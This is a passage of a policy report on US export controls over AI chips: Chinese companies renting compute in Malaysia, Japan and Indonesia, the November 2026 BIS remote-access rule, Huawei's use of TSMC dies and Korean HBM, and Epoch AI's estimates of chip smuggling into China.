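Other companies have made smaller deals. Noah Tan reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

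Alibaba's arrangements are less clear. Sources cited by TechSpot say Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, steadily moved AI training to foreign data centres after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. According to Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), the New York Times later reported that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

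Johor is the centre of this business. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball argue in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (2025) that ByteDance's relationship with Oracle, an American cloud company, made the state the world's second-largest AI hub. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that one campus there has the computing power of about 584,000 H100s. DayOne, a Singapore company, runs the campus, but Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips.

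ByteDance probably uses a large part of DayOne's capacity. A Korean article, Hwang (2026), *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다*, reports that one customer provided 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026 and that Reuters believes it was ByteDance. The customer's share of DayOne's chips may differ from its share of revenue, and DayOne has other sites. But even a tenth of the Johor campus would have nearly six times the computing power of the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in China over the summer.

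Nobody has published a measured total for Chinese renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, minus those that went to China, to companies that do not rent out chips, and to American AI labs. It assumes that Chinese customers rent everything that remains and nobody else rents any, so it is a ceiling and not a realistic estimate.

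The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth. That amount would increase China's total AI compute by about 60%, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. King published the range in May 2026, and by Epoch AI's estimate the Johor campus has since doubled, so 670,000 may now be too low. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know the real figure unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

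### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule still controls the chips, not the rental service. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies. BIS decides on applications case by case, so it may allow some of these rentals.

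BIS identifies Chinese customers by where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as it already did for chip buyers. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. The customer's headquarters determines whether the restrictions apply, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as applying to data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

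The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

An operator could therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without this licence. The limit is the same for H200s, which have the same TPP. For B200s, it is about 333 chips, or fewer than five of the 72-chip racks that ByteDance planned to use. All the named deals are far above the limit.

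| Customer and location | Chips | Combined TPP | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | about 1.3 billion | 108 times |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | about 540 million | 45 times |
| ByteDance, Indonesia (under consideration) | 7,000 B200s | about 250 million | 21 times |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells, assuming B200s | about 83 million | 7 times |

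A customer can still train a capable model below the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same training would take 757 H100s about five months. V3 was among the best open models of its time, but the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, and having only 757 H100s would severely limit a developer trying to match them.

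The limit applies to the combined number of chips in "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by dividing chips among its own buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites whose networks let them share resources and work as a unified whole. If a cloud company provides Chinese customers with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 800 and the company needs a licence.

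A change of use after export can also require a licence. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local customers, loses half of those customers a year later and offers to rent the idle chips to Tencent. It needs a licence even though the chips stay where they are, and even if it bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

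Data centres that were over the limit before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This gives a company a strong reason to comply if it expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less reason if it already has all the chips it wants.

The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok or suggests products in an online shop. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

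The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of the usual "AI" because of a recent executive order. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

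BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to suggest changes.

### Licences for five countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not any Chinese company will use them. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion. An earlier draft also included Norway and South Africa, according to press reports that Hwang cites. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

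Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The exemption also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. A Malaysian cloud company that wants 1,000 H100s for local hospitals and banks therefore needs a licence, but Microsoft could send the same chips to its own data centre in Johor without one.

Even with the exemption, an American company may still need a remote-access licence to rent to Chinese customers. Oracle, for example, needs one if it sends new chips to Johor knowing that ByteDance will use more than 12,000,000 TPP there. Only the remote-access requirement applies to Tencent's deal in Japan, because Japan is not one of the five countries.

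The five-country requirement is mainly a response to physical diversion, including the allegations about Megaspeed. It also makes the remote-access limit easier to enforce, since most non-American cloud companies in those countries will now have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about their plans before they receive chips. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

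### Three hard cases

A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several companies. Suppose ByteDance rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies. It would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the limit, but each data centre would be below it. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres but does not appear to add up all the chips that one customer rents. If ByteDance connected the ten sites to train one model, BIS might argue that they were linked, but the cloud companies might not know about each other. Noah Tan warned in May that developers could spread their work this way to hide its total size.

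Training one large model across ten cities is slow and difficult because of the long-distance connections. Running a finished model across several sites is much easier, since each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. The limit is therefore likely to work better against large training runs than against inference.

A foreign subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese under the headquarters test. The rule also covers access through an independent intermediary, because it applies to compute that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly. If Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba, as the New York Times reported, Alibaba's use would count even if the contract named only Speedmatrix.

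A company that has really moved is harder to classify. Suppose two Chinese founders own their company personally and move its headquarters, managers and most of its staff from Hangzhou to Singapore. The company no longer has a Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent company, so it may fall outside the limit. Data centres must still investigate whether people in China own or control it, but they would have trouble telling a real move from a rented office with a few employees.

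The recommender exemption creates a different problem, because the same chips can run video recommendations during the day and train a language model at night. Suppose ByteDance rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,500 of them for TikTok's recommendations during the day. If the exempt work does not count towards the limit, the other 500 chips are below it. At night, when fewer people are watching, ByteDance could switch 1,000 of the recommendation chips to training, and 1,500 chips would then be doing work that counts.

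The cloud company might not notice the change. Noah Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. The safest approach would be to exempt only chips that the customer can use for nothing but recommendations. That would make the exemption less useful to ByteDance, but without some separation between these chips and others, it could become a large loophole for ByteDance, which seems to rent the most.

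### Objections to the rule

The main argument for the rule is that it makes little sense to stop Tencent from buying a B200 but let it rent 15,000 of them in Japan. Critics reply that individual rentals may be less serious than their scale suggests. Noah Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could adapt a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too strong, since DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are much slower than Blackwells. The argument is also hard to apply to ByteDance's 36,000 chips.

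Some analysts also think Washington should save cloud controls for a crisis, when they could slow Chinese AI quickly. The United States keeps some of that leverage under the new rule, because BIS can approve or refuse individual deals. Another objection is that US agencies can legally collect information about foreign customers from American cloud companies. This is a stronger argument for letting Chinese companies rent from Oracle than for letting them rent from a Malaysian company. China, which makes 93% of the world's magnets, could also retaliate. In 2025 it answered an expansion of US export controls with sweeping restrictions on rare earths.

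#### Cost

Cloud companies now have to find out who their customers are, who owns those customers and sometimes what the customers are doing with the chips. These checks cost money, and the companies may lose customers who don't want to answer. Some foreign data centres might turn to Chinese chips, although Noah Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export.

The greater cost may fall on companies that borrowed to build for Chinese demand. DayOne obtained about $3.67 billion in additional financing in October for its expansion in Johor, according to Hwang. Its two largest customers provided 84.3% of its revenue in the first half of the year. If ByteDance had to leave, DayOne would still have to repay its loans. Companies with more American customers in their data centres face less risk.

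In early December, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three Chinese companies were already revising their spending on Nvidia because of the remote-access limits and wider US scrutiny of Nvidia's China business. This suggests that they expect the rule to have a real effect, and it supports the critics' warning that tighter limits will send more money to Chinese chipmakers.

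#### Past deployments

The legal dispute concerns data centres that rented to Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of some of those deployments. An operator that built a cluster for a Chinese customer in 2025 could reply that BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Nvidia also said publicly that the rules allowed such clusters.

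BIS seems to have a stronger legal position on future shipments, because it has clear authority to restrict a chip's export according to its intended use. Its authority is less clear when the chips arrived lawfully and without conditions, and the operator continues to serve the same customer. This may be why existing operators face the threat of restrictions on future exports under the rule.

#### The host countries

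Southeast Asian governments want both American chips and Chinese customers. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026), but projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still said that operators should comply with the US chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government was also preparing guidance for data centres on companies blacklisted by the US.

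Singapore responded more carefully. Its ministries said they did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They were also talking to US officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Such access would address the weakest part of the five-country requirement, which treats a Singapore bank with no Chinese customers as a greater risk than any American company.

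Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely effects. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also quotes Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, as saying, "It's still an interim rule."

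### Bills in Congress

The new rule leaves a gap inside the United States. Selling Nvidia chips to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so BIS has little control over who rents them. Noah Tan thinks Chinese companies probably already rent some chips in the United States but prefer other countries, where American agencies have less access to their data. The new limits abroad give them a reason to rent in the United States instead.

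The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access to restricted chips, including chips on American soil. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. It was still with the Senate Banking Committee in the summer of 2026, and no Senate vote appears to have followed.

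The House version of the bill applies to remote use of any item under BIS's jurisdiction, by any foreign person, if the Commerce Secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk. IAPS believes this could include finished software, which would give BIS power over foreign access to American AI models as well as chips. The Senate version covers only certain countries, including China, and only basic rented infrastructure. It might therefore not cover a Chinese company that trained its model on a managed platform, where the cloud company runs more of the software. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the Senate version.

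Each bill would give BIS the authority to restrict remote access, but neither would itself ban Chinese companies from renting chips. BIS would still have to write rules on which chips and customers need a licence. The bill could also settle some doubts about the November rule. One of its Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access under current law. A company challenging the rule in court would probably quote him.

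## Foreign-made dies and memory in Chinese AI chips

A Chinese-branded AI chip can consist largely of foreign silicon. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI processor in 2025, combines two processor dies with 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, a teardown found dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The parts travelled separately, so the leakage happened before a packaging plant assembled them into an AI chip.

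In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The breakthroughs may have been real, but Huawei was also using a large stock of foreign parts.

### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

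TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend processors until September 2020, when US rules cut Huawei off. Analysts then generally assumed that SMIC made the newer Ascend 910B. In October 2024 it emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC die inside one. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments. It also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders reportedly matched the die, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*

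Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist. The article raises an innocent explanation, that Huawei was using dies it had bought before the cut-off, but says it is doubtful that the company had enough to sell more than half a million processors in 2024.

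Later estimates make old stock an even less likely explanation. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the figure at more than 2.9 million (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*).

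Both numbers are plausible given what Huawei is thought to have spent. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that would pay for 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies of the Ascend's size (665 square millimetres), which makes about 4 million dies in total. If half of them worked, Huawei would have got 2 million good dies, and if 72% worked, 2.9 million.

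The dies were enough to support Huawei's AI business for two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that the company shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those chips needed about 2 million dies, so the higher estimate would cover them all, with some left for packaging failures. SMIC also made Ascend dies, so Huawei did not depend on TSMC for every chip.

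In response, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Reuters reported in November 2024. In January 2025 BIS added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List; 14 were in China and two in Singapore. Reuters reported that April that a US investigation of TSMC could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. The public evidence shows that TSMC made the dies, but not that it knew they were for Huawei.

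### The foundry rule

A foundry knows the size of a die and the process used to make it, but it may not know what the finished chip will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer can also have the die packaged elsewhere, with other dies and memory that the foundry never sees.

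BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry following that guidance would probably have missed the Sophgo order. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made with a 7-nanometre process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, an Ascend die would have about 44 billion. A bare die also has no HBM attached.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic die on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, the rule presumes that the die is a restricted data-centre AI chip. The foundry needs a licence to send it anywhere in the world unless it can rebut the presumption. The presumption covers many harmless products, including most recent phone processors, so the ways to rebut it matter.

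BIS published a list of 33 approved chip designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. TSMC can rely on Nvidia's own export classification of its chips because Nvidia is on the list, but Nvidia's H100 is still subject to export controls.

A designer that is not on the list can count as "authorised" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries and has no Chinese parent. It must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. From April 2026, a designer was also supposed to have applied for approved status, but Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed that requirement to the end of the year.

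The other way to overcome the presumption is for the finished package to contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the 2025 rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The total is estimated from the area of the dies and the transistor density of the manufacturing process. A phone processor with 20 billion transistors would qualify, but a package with two such dies would not.

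Either the foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm the total, and the foundry can do so only if it packages the chip itself outside China. BIS initially listed 24 approved packaging companies, and companies headquartered in China cannot join the list. If this rule had applied to Sophgo's order, Sophgo would have failed on both counts, because it was neither approved nor authorised and a single Ascend die was probably over the limit.

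A company that hides its real customer could still get chips with fewer transistors made. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they believed Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and a server processor. The processor would use TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than anything SMIC could offer. Making these chips for Huawei would be illegal however few transistors they had, but no one can tell from a transistor count who the customer is.

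In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave some chip designers fewer ways to rebut the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised and that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in a country that needs a licence for advanced AI chips. *미, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (Lee, 2026) reports that BIS sharply cut back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

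Suppose a new design firm in Singapore wants TSMC to make a chip with 10 billion transistors. Before November, an approved packager could have confirmed the count and TSMC could have shipped the chip without a licence. The firm now has fewer options and may need BIS approval even if it has no Chinese owners or customers. According to the Korean article, Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies fear they will lose business.

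### Why memory limits Chinese output

A processor die is of little use for large AI models without fast memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is difficult to make. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominate production. When BIS restricted HBM in December 2024, no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM2E, the generation Huawei was using in the 910B, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

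By late 2025 China had more processor dies than it had high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascend chips that year with enough HBM for every die, instead of 805,000. For 2026 they expected that it could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, but about 300,000 with only Chinese HBM. They also note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls and did not ask for more access to TSMC.

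China's main hope for domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, its largest memory manufacturer. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Turning a wafer into part of a finished Ascend chip takes about five months, so much of the production added in 2026 will not result in finished chips until 2027.

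### The stockpile

Chinese companies appear to have anticipated the memory controls. According to Rhodium, Huawei, Alibaba and others had reportedly been stockpiling HBM since early 2024. BIS announced the controls on 2 December and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. At the time, Rhodium predicted "a furious rush" to buy.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in that month. They put China's total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million. A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

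Much of this trade may have been lawful, because the December 2024 controls were not yet in force and Samsung could sell to Chinese customers that were not under other restrictions. However, US rules had restricted sales to Huawei since 2020. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after those rules, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei, which would be consistent with the companies' statements. The memory in the 910C is an older generation, HBM2E, so finding it there does not show that anyone broke the December 2024 controls.

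### Memory attached to simple chips

The evidence is weaker for a route that allegedly opened after the controls took effect. BIS restricts HBM sold on its own, but when HBM shares a package with a processor, the processor generally determines whether the package needs a licence. Someone could therefore attach restricted HBM to a cheap, unrestricted processor and send the package to China, where the buyer would remove the HBM and throw the processor away.

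SemiAnalysis appears to have been the first to publish this allegation, in April 2025. It accused CoAsia Electronics and Faraday of supplying such packages. Patel and colleagues later described the attached chips as non-functional and said that their firm had privately disclosed the scheme in January 2025. They believe the scheme stopped after they exposed it, because the companies' revenues returned to normal.

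The public revenue figures are consistent with the allegation, but they do not show what was in the packages or who received them. A distributor's sales can also jump because of a large legitimate order or higher memory prices. Epoch AI repeats the allegation and uses the same companies' revenues to estimate smuggling, so it is not independent confirmation, and it calls its estimate "highly speculative". The scheme is plausible but unproven without stronger evidence, such as a seized package, a customer's records or a court case.

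The results of Epoch AI's method also depend heavily on the price of memory. The method treats unusually high revenue as income from smuggling and assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte. At that price, $100 million of extra revenue would mean 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for about 69,000 of Huawei's newer chips with 96 gigabytes each. But AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026) reports that Chinese chip companies were paying several times the international price on grey markets. If the smugglers charged $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would mean about 23,000 chips.

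### How many chips China can make in 2026

Epoch AI has the most detailed estimate for 2026, 1.5 million Ascends, which it breaks down by type of memory. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's figures into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 on paper.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
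|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Without foreign HBM, Huawei could therefore make about 990,000 chips with the combined computing power of 500,000 H100s. Only 240,000 would have HBM. The other 750,000 would use memory less than half as fast as an H100's. Huawei designed them for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt, because that stage depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

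This helps explain why the total is much higher than the forecast by Patel and colleagues, who expected fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They focused mainly on chips with HBM and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. They estimated that Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, although the two estimates assume different Ascend models.

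Some reports also count dies instead of chips. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Since each 910C has two dies, 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs.

SMIC can probably make enough dies without TSMC. The new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of 665, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone dies work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the old Ascend dies and 35% of the new ones would work. At 35%, SMIC would need about 3,600 wafers a month to make dies for all the 950s in the table, or 6% of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expect from its advanced production lines in 2026.

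SMIC, however, takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Huawei also has to share SMIC's advanced lines with other customers, including the Beijing chip designer Cambricon. Cambricon needs HBM too, and Tom's Hardware says it was aiming to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

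Rising prices suggest that the memory shortage is real. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier (China Economic Review, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*). Cambricon and two smaller companies also raised their prices. In early December, Huawei asked potential buyers of its next model, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei researchers plan to present a new memory design at a conference in February, but presenting it would not show that anyone can manufacture it in quantity.

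Even an Ascend with only Chinese dies and memory depends on foreign technology. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) says SMIC's most advanced plant still uses equipment from US allies. He told Congress that China probably could not maintain its lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, without service from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. He also said a new plant using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

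## How many restricted chips have reached China

Nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers have brought into China. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that by the end of 2025 they had brought in as much computing power as 660,000 H100s. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI computing power in China. Most of the 660,000 is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

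### Why there is no direct count

Nvidia does not know where all its chips are a year after it sells them. Customs records would help only if exporters described their goods honestly. Chinese dealers have told reporters about relabelling shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

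Very little of the trade appears in public records. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the shipments that C4ADS found in trade data would contain only about 430 chips, so any larger figure has to be extrapolated.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with known diversions outside China and scales them up to account for undetected ones. The second multiplies the number of dealers inside China by how many chips each one sells. The two methods should give similar totals because every smuggled chip must leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a Chinese buyer.

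### Starting from known diversions

Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. To add up different models, it converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their speed at 8-bit operations. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, an H200 as 1 and a B200 as about 2.5. The 12 cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

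Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for about 111,000, so the two make up nearly 90% of the total. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 50,000 missing chips were B200s. If they had all been H100s, the Megaspeed figure would fall to 50,000.

Epoch AI next allows for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also applies a general discount, assuming that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate. Finally, it divides by the detection rate (the share of all smuggled compute that investigators and journalists have found), for which its central assumption is 25%.

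A rough calculation with the middle of each range shows how this works:

- Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other ten cases come to about 189,000 H100-equivalents.
- The 80% accuracy discount reduces this to about 151,000.
- Dividing by a detection rate of 25% raises it to about 600,000.

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with a random value for each uncertain number. The simulation also allowed for doubts about the ten smaller cases. The median estimate was about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

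### How much depends on the detection rate

The table scales up the same 282,000 H100-equivalents using three detection rates. It does not correct for doubtful allegations, so its totals are higher than Epoch AI's would be at the same rates.

| Assumed detection rate | Undetected H100-equivalents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,540,000 | about 2,820,000 |
| 25% | about 850,000 | about 1,130,000 |
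| 80% | about 70,000 | about 350,000 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, though both are based on the same evidence. The highest is about equal to ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China, including lawful imports, Chinese-made chips and rented chips. Therefore, either the detection rate is probably higher than 10% or some of the allegations are probably false.

If the detection rate is 25%, the 850,000 undetected H100-equivalents would require about three more schemes the size of Super Micro's and three more the size of Megaspeed's, or about 300 schemes of the average size of the other ten cases. Hundreds of smaller schemes seem more plausible, because large orders leave so many records that six more giant schemes would probably have been noticed.

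The detection rate probably differs between large and small schemes. Suppose investigators have found half the compute in schemes as large as the top two, but only 5% of the rest. The total would be about 1.1 million, nearly the same as with a single detection rate of 25%, but more than half of it would come from small schemes.

Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on estimates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like financial fraud than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This happened in the Super Micro case. Tax authorities can audit randomly chosen taxpayers to learn how much their normal checks miss, but nobody has inspected a random sample of Chinese data centres, so the 25% is a reasonable guess by analogy rather than a measurement.

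Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate, a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Using the footnote's range would hardly change the central estimate, because the medians are nearly identical, but it would raise the low end. In the simplified calculation, the total is 350,000 at a rate of 80% and 470,000 at 60%.

### Starting from dealers in China

Epoch AI's other method uses news reports by journalists who contacted chip dealers in China. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips, while the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year. It widens the range to 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer reports counted dealers.

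The number of chips each dealer sells is much less certain. Following CNAS, Epoch AI generally assumes between 204 and 12,000 a year. Typical values for 2024 would be 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips together. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, while users arrange to import the rest themselves. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips for the year.

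A few very large dealers could push the total much higher. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips entered China between April and July 2025, while Washington was restricting the H20. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, so Gate of the Era would have sold more than 9,000 in about three months. Epoch AI therefore allows for dealers selling at a rate of up to about 40,000 chips a year during that period.

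This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the model multiplies one uncertain number by another. If there were twice as many dealers as expected and each sold three times as much, the total would be six times as high.

To measure the market another way, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. When sellers stated a quantity, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same chips, and brokers may advertise chips they only hope to obtain.

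### Why the combined estimate is 660,000

Epoch AI's combined median is higher than one might first expect from the two estimates behind it. The midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000 is 615,000, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower figure, the diversion estimate, so a simple weighted average would fall below 615,000.

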